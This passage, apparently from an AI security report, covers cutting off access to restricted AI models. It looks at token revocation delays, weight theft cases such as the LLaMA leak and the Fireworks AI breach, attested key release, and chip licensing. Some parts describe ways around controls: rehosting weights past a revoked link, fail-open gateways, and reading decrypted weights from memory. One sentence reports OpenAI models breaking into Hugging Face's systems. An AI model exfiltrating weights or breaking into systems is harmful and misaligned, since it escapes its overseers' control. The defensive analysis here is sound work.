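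A certificate's expiry doesn't stop someone who has stolen its key if the owner renews with the same key, because certificates are public and the thief can download the new one. Langley, who proposed certificates lasting a few days, noted that the key wouldn't have to change each time: "If you want to 'revoke' a certificate, just stop renewing it." That works well once the owner knows about the theft. To lock out a thief nobody has noticed, the owner's software has to create a new key at every renewal. Before Heartbleed, up to 53% of replacement certificates reused the old key.

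The main drawback of short lifetimes is that every website must renew its certificate often. Someone who replaces certificates by hand can manage one a year, but eight would be a nuisance, and the 55 needed with a 160-hour lifetime would be unmanageable. Automation solves this problem, but it can fail. If a site renews its 160-hour certificate halfway through, it has 80 hours to fix a failure in its own software or at the certificate authority before browsers start warning visitors away from a legitimate site. Expiry therefore fails closed, which the industry spent years avoiding in revocation checks, though it gives sites several days' grace.

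That seems a good trade for sites that have automated renewal, and the shorter limits will push others to automate too. Automation also helps in emergencies, because a site can replace a certificate within a day when its authority has to revoke it. Authorities will still need to revoke certificates for many years. The Chrome Root Program's *Moving forward together* warns that the compromise of a single intermediate authority, which issues certificates on behalf of a larger one, could require revoking tens or hundreds of millions of certificates.

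### Revocation depends on the check

A revocation takes effect only where software checks for it. A gateway that caches the results of key checks, as LiteLLM's does, may keep accepting a revoked key, just as a browser with an old CRL accepts a revoked certificate. Short-lived tokens limit this delay in the same way that short-lived certificates do.

An AI provider or its cloud partner normally runs the servers that check whether an API key has been revoked, so a thief with a stolen key can't block that check as easily as the thief in the café can block an OCSP query. That advantage disappears if the only check on individual users takes place in a gateway on a contractor's network. An intruder who controls that network could cut the gateway off from updates, and a gateway that fails open would then keep accepting a revoked user. The provider would see the revocation in its own records and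 could easily assume that the user had lost access. To find out, it would have to try a revoked credential on each route, as Huston did.

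## Stolen model weights

Revocation can't stop someone who has copied a model's weights, because the copy runs on hardware that never contacts the provider. The thief also has the model itself rather than an imitation produced by distillation. Even if the provider detects the theft within an hour and disables every credential the thief used, the thief can keep running the model indefinitely.

The provider's best chance to stop the theft is while the files are still leaving its network. A thief can copy a one-terabyte model in 76 minutes at 220 megabytes a second. If the storage servers can send out only one megabyte a second, copying takes more than 11 days. The median intruder in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for longer than that, 14 days, so the limit helps only if someone also watches the traffic.

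### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta's LLaMA was a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Meta sent a download link to researchers whose applications it approved, rather than running the models as a service. Within a week someone had posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a way of sharing files in which each downloader also sends pieces to others.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Time since the leak |
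|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Meta announces LLaMA | 7 days before |
| March 3 | The torrent appears on 4chan | 0 |
| March 6 | Meta asks Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to remove copies | 3 days |
| March 10 | A programmer releases llama.cpp, free software for running LLaMA on ordinary computers | 7 days |
| March 20 | Meta sends GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a program that downloads the weights | 17 days |
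| March 21 | GitHub acts on the notice | 18 days |
| July 18 | Meta releases the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download | 137 days |

Meta managed to revoke only the leaker's download link. In a March 6 interview, the programmer behind llama-dl, known as shawwn, said the torrent was going to take more than 16 hours. But the leaker had accidentally included their own link to Meta's server, which still worked and delivered the files at 220 megabytes a second. After shawwn publicized the link, Meta disabled it within two hours. About 90 minutes after deciding to get around the block, shawwn had put a full copy on a Cloudflare storage service and changed llama-dl to use it.

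Meta closed the link after two hours, which would be a respectable time for disabling an API key. At two bytes per parameter, the four models total about 235 gigabytes, which takes 18 minutes to download at about 220 megabytes per second. At that speed, anyone who saw the announcement could have downloaded all four six times before the link closed.

Hugging Face and GitHub both complied with the takedown requests they received. In a notice on one of the disputed pages, Hugging Face also invited the uploader and Meta to discuss the request in public (osanseviero, *Legal issue(s)*). Meta's notice to GitHub named only one repository, llama-dl, but GitHub applied it to 403 because Meta's agent believed that all or most of the copies infringed equally (Meta, 2023). The llama-dl program downloaded the weights but didn't contain them, so removing it made the model harder for casual users to find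 and had no effect on the torrent.

In June, a letter from the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) described the model as available to "anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". The two senators who wrote it asked Meta whether it had considered offering access through an API instead. An API would have let Meta cut off a researcher who broke the rules, but, as the senators acknowledged, it would also have ruled out some of the research Meta wanted to encourage. Outsiders can study and modify a model much more freely when they have the weights.

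Meta told Vice, in *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that it stood by its approach. That position was defensible for LLaMA, since Meta publicly released the model's successor less than five months later, but it would be much harder to defend for a model that can write working exploits.

Personal download links help a company find the leaker. shawwn expected Meta to look up whose link was in the torrent. Identifying the leaker could deter other researchers from leaking, but it can't recover the leaked copies.

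### Fireworks AI, October 2026

The clearest confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 is a smaller one at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers. In November, the company confirmed that a breach in early October had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

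*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's notice, describes the stolen models as unfinished weights, which could be versions saved partway through training. Fireworks' customers often use open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the thieves may have gained little beyond a customer's partly trained adaptation. The attackers apparently wanted access tokens to resell, and may have taken the weights incidentally.

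Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on October 6. Three days later, it announced that the attackers had reached internal keys but that it had found no sign they had reached model data. It reported the stolen weights on November 9, a month later. A company can detect a break-in promptly and still take weeks to learn that the intruder reached a model.

A second intrusion began on October 23 at a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Fireworks detected it on October 24, the day the attackers reached those machines. It revoked and replaced credentials, removed unnecessary permissions and temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading some datasets themselves. It has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since October 25. Fireworks responded quickly but couldn't recover the copied files.

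*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Notion, a Fireworks customer that makes workplace software, did not learn of the incident until November 2. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted its data there. On November 6, Fireworks told Notion that the attackers might have accessed customer data.

### What a provider can still do

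After a theft, a provider has to rely on other people to act.

| Measure | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Takedown notice to a host | Public copies and download links at companies that comply | Torrents and private copies |
| Request to a cloud company | A thief who rents that company's machines | A thief with their own hardware, or a cloud company that refuses |
| Lawsuit or prosecution | People and companies that a court can identify and punish | Copies that others hold, and thieves abroad |
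| Warning to likely targets | People who can repair their software or watch for attacks | Targets that nobody thought to warn |

Takedown notices rest on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights, since a training program rather than a person sets the numbers. Even a valid notice has to be sent to someone, and a torrent has no central host to receive it. The site Pirate Face (*Turn AI into torrents that live forever*) offers openly released models as torrents that it says "can never be taken down". That is hard to guarantee, because a torrent stops working when nobody shares it any more. But the same technique would work for stolen weights, and popular ones would have plenty of people sharing them.

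A capable thief may never publish the weights. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a state such as Russia couldn't profit from selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the computing infrastructure to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee makes an exception for a very competitive model that wasn't previously public, and a restricted model could fit that description. Otherwise the thief has good reason to use the model privately, which leaves the provider with no public copy or service to send a notice about.

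Cloud companies could help cut off a stolen model because large models need expensive hardware, which many thieves would have to rent. But thieves may not need to rent much of it. For example, shawwn estimated that the largest LLaMA model could run on a single high-end chip for about $2 an hour. The cloud company also has to work out which customer is running the stolen model. Some clouds rent machines whose memory the operator can't read, which is meant to protect customers' secrets but would also hide a stolen model. The model's provider would need to supply a lead, such as an account name or a network address.

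Courts can punish thieves within their jurisdiction. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco upheld a jury's verdict that Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, had stolen the company's AI trade secrets. The judge dismissed the economic espionage charges for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). The case concerned AI secrets generally and did not involve a confirmed theft of weights, but it suggests that proving a theft can be easier than proving who it was meant to benefit.

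Warning likely targets is probably the most useful measure for a model with dangerous cyber abilities, because it works even if nobody finds the thief. Software makers could use the provider's copy to look for the flaws that the thief's copy would find.

The provider can also secure its remaining copies. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" one of them, an internal prototype, Fortune (2026) reported. Such measures make a later theft less likely, but they wouldn't affect a copy that had already been stolen.

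### Encrypted weights and attested key release

Several proposals would give the provider back some power to revoke. One is to encrypt the weights and release the key only to a machine that can prove what software it is running. The proof is called attestation. The details vary, but the process goes roughly like this:

1. The provider encrypts the weights and stores the key on a key server. The encrypted files are useless without the key.
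2. A machine starts the model-serving software in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that isolates the software from the rest of the computer. Even the machine's operator can't read the memory there.
3. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret built into the chip. The graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the model's calculations, signs a report on its own state.
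4. The key server verifies the signatures and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. It should also check that the machine's owner may still run the model.
5. If everything matches, the key server sends the key in a form that only this environment can open.
6. The software inside decrypts the weights and begins to answer requests.

*Amulet* (2025) describes a version for customers' own devices, which must pass attestation before downloading the encrypted model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes data center hardware in which an Intel processor and Nvidia GPUs each produce an attestation report. Until the reports pass, the GPU does not release the keys that protect its communications. The hardware also encrypts data traveling between the chips.

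A thief who copies only the encrypted files can't use them, because the thief's machine can't pass the check required to get the key. The provider can also revoke a customer's access, to a limited extent, by removing the customer's machines from the list. The key server then refuses their next request for the key.

However, a machine that already holds the key keeps running, perhaps for months if nobody restarts it. To prevent this, the provider can lease the key, so that the approved software has to renew its permission every hour, for example, and erase the key and the decrypted weights if it can't. A dishonest operator can't get around this by disconnecting the machine from the network, because the software stops when the lease runs out, though this requires a clock that the operator can't turn back. Renewals add little traffic, since ten thousand machines renewing once an hour send the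 key server fewer than three requests a second.

Leased keys would be especially useful when another company runs the model. In June 2026, Anthropic had to ask AWS to turn off Fable 5 on Bedrock. If AWS's machines had needed to renew their keys every hour from a server that Anthropic controlled, Anthropic could have stopped the model there within an hour by refusing the renewal.

None of these controls helps if someone takes the decrypted weights. That copy no longer needs the key, so it can run on any suitable computer without contacting the key server. For example, an insider who can add programs to the approved list could add one that writes the decrypted weights to a disk, and that program would pass attestation. The provider should therefore require more than one person to approve changes to the list.

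### Decrypted weights in memory

The other way to steal weights is to read them from the machine's memory. Nvidia sells Hopper and Blackwell GPUs with protections against this, but *CloakLM* (2026) points out that they only control who may read the GPU's main memory and don't encrypt its contents. The weights are left unencrypted because the GPU needs them constantly, and decrypting them at every access would slow it down too much. A flaw in the access control could therefore expose the whole model.

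Model weights can be much easier to steal from smaller devices. According to *Tessera* (2026), device makers increasingly want to license a model to each device separately, but the customer has physical possession of the device. In the paper's experiment on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an Nvidia computer for robots and similar machines, the researchers recovered all the weights of three small models through an ordinary system file that gives access to memory, without exploiting any flaw. The experiment doesn't show that data-center GPUs are equally exposed, but it does show that encrypting the stored file achieves little if anyone who controls the device can read the decrypted version.

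Each of these papers also proposes a remedy. *Tessera* decrypts weights only as they enter the small memory inside the chip. *CloakLM* disguises how the weights are laid out in GPU memory. *Amulet* scrambles the weights inside the trusted environment so that an ordinary GPU can calculate with them without holding the originals. These are research designs, and a provider would want others to try to break them before relying on them to protect a dangerous model.

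The general name for this kind of protection is confidential computing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, ranks it fourth in importance and describes it as something that laboratories and governments "could turn to", which suggests that it was not yet standard practice in July 2026. RAND, a US research institute, had earlier urged companies to start investing immediately in protecting weights, in case models became much more capable within a few years. Models have since become much more capable, so the advice looks sound.

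### Chips that need a renewable license

A more drastic proposal would put the check in the chip. The chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid license, a small file signed by the manufacturer or a regulator that covers a set period or amount of computing. The chip would verify the signature and track how much time or computing remained. If the issuer declined to renew the license, the chip would slow down or stop when it ran out.

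A license issuer, unlike a key server, could act against someone who had already decrypted the weights, because the thief still needs chips to run them. But chips can't detect whether a model is stolen, so the issuer would have to know which ones the thief was using. Withholding licenses for those chips would also stop everything else running on them. If licenses lasted 30 days and the issuer refused the next renewal, the thief's chips would keep working for 15 more days on average.

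The thief could also use older chips, which have no such lock. One server may be enough to look for software flaws, so licenses would do little against a small group with a stolen model. They would do more against someone who wanted to serve the model to millions of people or train a successor, since either would take thousands of chips. Even then, chipmakers would have to build in the lock years before anyone needs it. For data-center chips, the idea still seems to be mostly a proposal.

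### Cost, outages and control

Protecting model weights uses computing power. If it slowed each GPU by 5%, a provider with 100,000 GPUs would need about 5,300 more to do the same work, which would cost nearly $160 million at an assumed $30,000 each. That expense is a strong objection to protecting every model this way, but only a weak objection to protecting a restricted model that runs on a small fraction of those GPUs.

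Leases and licenses also fail closed. With one-hour leases, a key server that is down for an hour shuts off the model for every honest customer. A 24-hour lease would survive most outages, but a revoked machine could keep running for up to a day. Short-lived certificates involve the same tradeoff, and running several key servers in different places eases it.

The most serious objection to requiring licenses for chips is the power it would give whoever controls the licenses. The June order reached customers in other countries only because they depended on servers run by Anthropic and its partners. If chips needed licenses from an American company, a similar order could shut down computers that foreign hospitals and laboratories own, and stop all the unrelated work on them. A stolen signing key would be just as bad, because whoever held it could license any chip.

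This problem is much milder with a leased key for one restricted model, because the key server can turn off only that model and customers know the terms before they accept them. Providers have good reason to adopt leased keys for their most dangerous models now, even while the argument over chips continues.

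## The technical design of a fast cut-off

As long as a model runs only on servers that the provider or its partners control, those servers can reject an intruder's next request. How soon they do so after an order to revoke access depends mainly on whether they check each credential against a central record or only verify its signature.

### Looking up a credential or trusting its signature

Many web services follow the OAuth standards when they issue access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard way for a server that receives a request to check whether the token is active, by sending it to the service that issued it. Once the issuer revokes a token, the next check shows that it is inactive.

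A signed token makes the lookup unnecessary. It contains the holder's identity, permissions and expiry time, and the issuer's digital signature shows that nobody has altered it. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that a server receiving such a token from Entra ID, Microsoft's login system, checks the signature and expiry time itself, without checking the token with Entra ID. The issuer can't remove its signature from a copy somebody already has. In Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for programming teams, deleting a user's account could therefore take up to an hour to take effect, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*.

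| | Central lookup | Signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Delay after revocation | Until the next lookup, plus any time that servers cache answers or copies of the record lag behind | Up to the token's whole lifetime, unless the issuer also sends out revocation messages |
| Load on the issuer | One lookup per request | One renewal per token lifetime |
| If the record is unreachable | The server has to refuse everyone or let everyone in | Existing tokens work until they expire, but nobody can get a new one |

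Looking up every request can create much more load than renewing signed tokens. Suppose a provider handles a billion requests a day from a million customer programs. Checking each request requires about 11,600 lookups a second. If the programs use signed tokens that last an hour, the issuer handles about 278 renewals a second, or about 3,300 if the tokens last five minutes.

Caching lookup results, as LiteLLM's gateway does, reduces the load but lets revoked tokens work a little longer. Richer notes that highly sensitive systems can turn caching off and accept the extra load. The provider of a restricted model can easily handle that load. If 5,000 people each send a request every ten seconds, the record has to handle 500 lookups a second. Each lookup might add a few milliseconds to a response that takes the model several seconds to generate.

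Outages are the harder problem for central lookups. On June 12, 2025, a central data store that many Cloudflare products used for settings and authentication failed, causing an outage of 2 hours and 28 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (Cloudflare, 2025) reports that the company's login service, Access, refused every identity-based login during the outage. In another outage that November, most new Access logins failed but existing sessions continued. Honest users who were already logged in could keep working, but an intruder with an existing session would also have kept access.

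AWS combines the two methods. It issues temporary credentials that nobody can revoke before they expire, but it checks their permissions at every use, according to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. An administrator can therefore stop an intruder by removing the credential's permissions. The credentials last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, and AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that a change in permissions may take a few minutes to take effect.

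According to AWS's resilience guidance, an AWS region can also authorize requests while it is cut off from the global endpoint of the permission system. This keeps customers' systems running, but a denial issued during the outage presumably can't reach that region until the connection returns.

Combining short-lived signed tokens with a server-side access check would suit a restricted AI model well. The token would identify the user, and the server would check on every request whether that user may still use the model.

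### The longest access that can remain

A simple formula gives the worst case after someone orders a cut-off:

longest remaining access = min(token lifetime, push delay) + longest uninterrupted job

The push delay is the time a revocation message takes to reach every server. If the provider sends no such messages, access ends only when the token expires. The last term accounts for jobs that began just before the servers started refusing the token, which may run to completion.

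The formula assumes that the intruder can't get a new token. Many services issue a refresh token along with each access token, which the customer's software uses to get the next access token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires services that follow the standard to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens. If a service revokes only the refresh token, the intruder can keep using the current access token until it expires.

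Two hypothetical designs show how much the terms matter. The hourly rate is the charges per hour that a thief ran up on a small company's stolen Gemini key in February 2026.

| | Slow design | Fast design |
|---|---|---|
| Token lifetime | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Push delay | No push | 30 seconds |
| Longest uninterrupted job | 10 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Longest remaining access | 70 minutes | 35 seconds |
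| Cost at $1,715 an hour | About $2,000 | About $17 |

The Gemini thief had already run up $82,314 in 48 hours. If nobody notices a theft like that for two days, the fast design reduces the total loss by only about 2%, the same saving as noticing the theft 70 minutes earlier.

Short tokens are still useful in the fast design because a push can fail to reach a server. When that happens, the token expires there within five minutes and any job stops five seconds later, so the thief's use after the order costs at most $145.

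Microsoft has chosen long tokens instead, according to a second guide with the same title, Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, which covers Entra ID in general. Tokens normally last an hour. Microsoft tried shorter ones and found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk. Services such as Exchange, its email system, now receive a message when, for example, an administrator disables an account or someone changes a password. The message usually arrives almost at once but can take up to 15 minutes. Because expiry now matters less, Microsoft lets tokens for these services last up to 28 hours.

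Microsoft says the longer lifetime doesn't weaken security, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) warns that long lifetimes aren't necessarily good. That warning seems justified for anything dangerous. If a message got lost, a thief could keep using a 28-hour token for more than a day, which would cost $48,020 at the Gemini thief's rate. Email users would complain if they had to log in again every few minutes, but software that calls an AI model can renew its token automatically.

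### Where the dollar comparison misleads

The $1,984 saving is a poor guide to whether the engineering project is worthwhile, because it assumes that every hour of access does the same harm. That isn't true of a model that can find and exploit software flaws.

The results are very different for the earlier hypothetical intruder, who needs only one success and takes six hours on average to get it. The table shows this intruder's chance of succeeding before access ends, if they use all the time each design leaves them.

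| Time until detection and the order | Slow design | Fast design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 19% | 1.5% |
| 6 hours | 70% | 63% |
| 48 hours | 99.97% | 99.97% |

If the provider needs two days to notice, neither design helps against this intruder, though the fast one would still save $1,984 in computing costs. If it notices within five minutes, the fast design prevents most of the danger. If a successful attack would do $10 million of damage, reducing its probability by 17 percentage points is worth about $1.7 million per incident. A fast cut-off becomes more valuable as detection gets better, so a provider that has invested in one should also invest in the other.

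### Permission for one person and one model

To stop one person, the server must identify the person behind each request. On AWS, many people can use the same role, a set of permissions that a user takes on temporarily. The simplest emergency control ends every session under a role, including those of honest users, who may lose unsaved work.

AWS also lets administrators block one person. When someone takes on a role, the organization can attach a "source identity" to the session. Nobody can change it afterward, and it stays attached if the person switches roles. A rule that denies that identity doesn't affect anyone else's permissions. The ordinary session name is less reliable for this because it can change when the person switches roles.

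An AI provider could use a fixed identity in the same way, along with separate permissions for each person and model. OpenAI already has such permissions for its cybersecurity models.

A provider also needs to be able to cut off one person's access to one model quickly. In Microsoft's system, disabling a whole account normally takes effect within 15 minutes, but removing a person from a group can take up to a day. If a provider used group membership on such a system to control access to a restricted model, revoking a person's access to that model could take much longer than disabling their account. When a group change must apply immediately, Microsoft advises administrators to end the user's sessions as well.

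Continuous access evaluation also doesn't support guest accounts, which organizations commonly use for people from other companies. This gap matters to an AI provider because the reported unauthorized access to Mythos came through a contractor.

Binding a token to a device keeps it from spreading to other people. An ordinary token works for anyone who has a copy. With a bound token, the process goes roughly like this:

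1. The user's computer creates a private key and a matching public key. It keeps the private key, preferably in a chip that won't release it.
2. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token and signs the token.
3. The computer uses the private key to sign a proof that it sends with each request.
4. The server refuses the request unless the proof matches the fingerprint.

A device-bound token works only with a private key that stays on the original computer, so a stranger who copies the token from a chat can't use it. Microsoft offers these tokens so that a thief can't use a stolen refresh token to get new access tokens.

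API Evangelist (2026) points out that a token can still be genuine after its owner has lost the right to use it, and binding doesn't change that. A dismissed contractor with a bound token on the right laptop would still get in until the server checked newer information. Binding also doesn't stop an intruder who controls the computer itself, as METR's attacker did, and can send requests from there. It mainly reduces the number of people a provider may have to cut off.

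### Switches from one key to a whole model

A provider doesn't always know exactly who the intruder is, so it needs switches of several sizes.

| Switch | What it stops | Who else may lose access |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Requests that use one credential | Any honest software that shares the key |
| Person | All of one person's credentials | Nobody, if each person has a separate identity |
| Account | Everyone at one customer | The customer's honest staff |
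| Partner | One contractor, reseller or cloud route | Everyone who depends on that partner |
| Region | Service from one group of data centers | Customers there, unless another region can serve them |
| Model | All use of one model | Everyone who uses it |

The narrowest switch that certainly includes the intruder is usually best, and the provider can readmit honest users as it verifies them. The region switch is useful when servers in one place don't respond to a narrower order. The model switch requires no information about users, so Anthropic could use it in June when it couldn't check nationalities.

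Blocking tokens that an intruder already holds requires a rule based on when they were issued. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that denies every session that began before a cutoff, which AWS sets about 30 seconds in the future. Suppose an administrator presses the button at 12:00:00, and ten seconds later the intruder gets a new credential in a region that hasn't received the rule. Because the cutoff is 12:00:30, AWS refuses that credential as soon as the rule reaches the region. With a cutoff of 12:00:00, the credential would work for hours.

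This button ends sessions but doesn't stop anyone from starting another. An intruder who can still log in gets a new credential after 12:00:30, and the rule doesn't affect long-term keys. The provider therefore has to disable the login or key behind the session first. Otherwise the button interrupts all the honest users and delays the intruder by only half a minute.

### Streams, batches and agents

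A server usually checks permission when a request arrives, so revoking access two minutes into a ten-minute job may not stop that job.

Microsoft notes that when several people are editing a file together, a policy change may not remove someone's access immediately. The person loses access when they close the document or the program, or after an hour if the organization restricts access by network address. An administrator can shorten that hour to 15 minutes or less. An AI provider has to deal with at least three kinds of long-running work.

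A streamed answer is the easiest to stop. The model produces it a few words at a time, so the server can check a list of revoked users every few seconds and close the connection if the user is on it. Assuming the model produces 100 tokens a second, an intruder would get up to 500 more tokens with a check every five seconds, compared with 60,000 if the stream ran for another ten minutes.

Batch jobs can account for most of the delay in cutting off access. A customer may submit thousands of questions at once for the provider to answer when it has spare capacity. If a batch can run for 24 hours and the server checks permission only at the start, a revocation that takes 30 seconds to reach the server leaves up to 24 hours and 30 seconds of access. The server should check again before each question and before it lets anyone download the results, because finished answers still on the provider's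 servers are among the few that the provider can keep from an intruder.

An AI agent makes many separate requests to the model, so its next request fails once the provider has revoked its credential. But the agent may have started other programs, passed the work to further agents, or received credentials for other services. If those programs and agents run on the provider's machines, the provider needs a record linking each one to the person or key that started it in order to stop them. If they run on the intruder's own computer, the provider can refuse to supply the model but can't stop a program the model has already written.

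### Revocation messages to partners

When a cloud company serves the model, an order to revoke access has to pass from one company to another. In 2013, Lodderstedt and colleagues noted that revoking a signed token immediately required a private arrangement between the issuer and the servers that accept the token, because no standard covered the exchange.

In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops standards for online identity, approved the Shared Signals Framework, a standard way for one system to send security events to another. It also approved the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines the events, including one reporting that a session is no longer valid. *OpenID CAEP 1.0* covers "human or robotic users", so the same message can describe a person's session or a program's.

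Software with its own account matters a great deal here because much of the traffic to an AI model comes from it. Microsoft's system first covered people using email and documents. *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that an August 2026 post on Microsoft's community site described instant revocation of software accounts' tokens.

Companies can still implement CAEP in different ways. The OpenID Foundation had drafted a profile to make their systems work together, but reviewers asked for changes, and its working group decided in September 2026 to restart the review (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026). Parecki's *Global Token Revocation* (2026) proposes a more direct command that a security tool could use to tell another company's login service to revoke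 all of a user's tokens. The proposal's February version was a draft set to expire on August 29, 2026.

Even with a shared format, the AI provider and the cloud company have to agree beforehand on how to identify each customer, because the provider's account number may mean nothing to the cloud company. They should also agree that the cloud company will reply twice, once when the message arrives and again when its servers have begun refusing the user. With only the first reply, the system could report success while the order is still waiting in a queue.

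The software that sends the requests may need changes too. Microsoft's older programs kept using a stored token until it expired, because no server would refuse it earlier. They needed an update to handle an early refusal and request a new token. A refusal blocks an intruder even if their program can't handle it, but a legitimate customer's program might crash or keep repeating a request that can't succeed.

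### Testing that access has ended

In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon, of the security company Aikido, shows why a provider shouldn't trust a message that a key is gone. Leon created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had worked for several minutes.

In ten trials, the deleted keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of around 16. Meanwhile, Google's console showed that the key could no longer make requests. At the thief's rate of $1,715 an hour, 23 minutes would cost $657. Leon's tests included Gemini keys of this type.

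The delay depended more on the type of credential than on Google's size. Deletion took effect in about a minute for a newer type of Gemini key and in about five seconds for a service account key. Leon cites another researcher's finding that deleted AWS keys kept working for four seconds, long enough to create new credentials. Google closed Leon's report as "won't fix" because it considered the delay a known property of the system. That reason is weak, because deletion takes effect much faster for Google's newer keys.

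A single test request would often have given the wrong impression of whether a deleted key still worked. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. The success rate also varied with where the requests came from. In the first minute of one test, Google accepted the deleted key in 82% of requests from a machine in the eastern United States, 60% from one in Europe and 32% from one in Southeast Asia.

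If 5% of requests still succeed after a cut-off, a single test request has a 95% chance of being refused, which would make the cut-off look complete. Assuming each request reaches a server at random, the tester would have to send 90 requests to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one succeed, which takes less than 25 seconds at four requests a second. The provider should repeat the test in every region and through every partner, and again a few minutes later.

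Each round should include a request with a valid credential that ought to succeed. If that request also fails, the service may be down, and the intruder could get back in when it recovers. For the same reason, a timeout isn't proof of revocation. The reply should be an error indicating that the credential is invalid or lacks permission.

Under the OAuth revocation standard, a server returns the success code both when it has revoked a token and when it does not recognize the token. Lodderstedt and colleagues reasoned that an invalid token is already useless, so the user's software has nothing left to do. But an analyst who pastes in the wrong string during an emergency also gets the success code, and could wrongly conclude that the leaked token has been revoked.

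AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* tells customers to check that permission changes have spread before relying on them. Leon advises treating every deletion of a Google key as a 30-minute operation and watching the key's usage during that time.

### The danger of instant global changes

A cut-off that reaches every server in seconds uses the same kind of machinery that has taken down large parts of the internet. Google's outage of June 12, 2025, began in Service Control, the system that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services has authorization and is within its quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status notice from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's account:

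| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| May 29 | Google adds new quota checks to Service Control, with a flaw that nothing yet triggers |
| June 12, about 17:45 UTC | A policy change containing blank fields enters the database and spreads worldwide within seconds |
| Immediately afterward | Service Control reads the blank fields and crashes in every region |
| Within 10 minutes | Engineers find the cause |
| Within 40 minutes | They finish turning off the faulty check with a "red button" that they had built in advance |
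| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The region in Iowa recovers fully |

Iowa took longest to recover because all its servers restarted at once and overloaded the database they needed. Revoking every customer's token at once could cause a similar rush, because a million programs that normally renew their tokens over an hour would all request new ones immediately. Programs can avoid this by each waiting a random time before trying again.

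Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025, also began with a small piece of data. Every five minutes, Cloudflare generated a file that helped its servers recognize automated traffic, and sent the file to its whole network so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks. A database change duplicated entries in the file, doubling its size. The servers had room for 200 entries of a certain kind and normally used about 60. When the larger file exceeded the limit, the software crashed. Cloudflare (2025) reports that traffic began failing at 11:20 UTC, had mostly recovered by 14:30 and was back to normal at 17:06.

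In both outages, the data spread as intended, but the software that read it couldn't handle it. A list of revoked users could cause the same kind of outage if the servers mishandled a malformed entry.

An outage can also prevent a revocation. During Cloudflare's outage, most customers couldn't log in to the control panel, and changes to Access settings failed or spread very slowly. A customer who found an intruder that afternoon might have been unable to cut off their access.

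Both companies decided to roll out changes more slowly. Google promised to spread data in steps and allow time to check for problems, even where the business wants the data to be the same worldwide almost instantly. It also promised that Service Control would let requests through if one of its checks stopped working. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes a system that sends most changes to a small part of the network first, watches for errors and automatically reverses a bad change.

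These rules work well for quotas and traffic settings but badly for cutting off an intruder. If a provider sent out a revocation in ten steps, three minutes apart, the last servers would get it after 27 minutes instead of 30 seconds. Letting requests through after a failed check would be even worse, for the same reason as in browsers.

Emergency switches can also cause outages. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare used a global kill switch to disable a faulty testing tool. According to Cloudflare's account of the incident, staff followed the standard procedure and had used the switch before, but never on that type of rule. This exposed an old software error that caused an outage. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* reports that the outage lasted 25 minutes and affected 28% of the company's web traffic.

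### A narrow and rehearsed deny path

A provider can keep ordinary changes slow and build a separate, fast path that carries only denials. Each message would contain little more than the identifier of a key, person, account, partner, region or model, and the time the denial takes effect. It couldn't grant access, change a quota or install software. The program that reads these messages could then be short enough for engineers to test thoroughly with blank, duplicate and oversized entries.

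A system that blocks access must never treat an empty identifier as meaning "everyone". In February 2026, Cloudflare introduced an automatic task to delete customers' blocks of internet addresses that were due for removal. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the task left its filter value empty, and the database treated this as a request for every block. By the time an engineer stopped the task 50 minutes later, it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, or 25%. Full recovery took more than six hours from the start of the incident.

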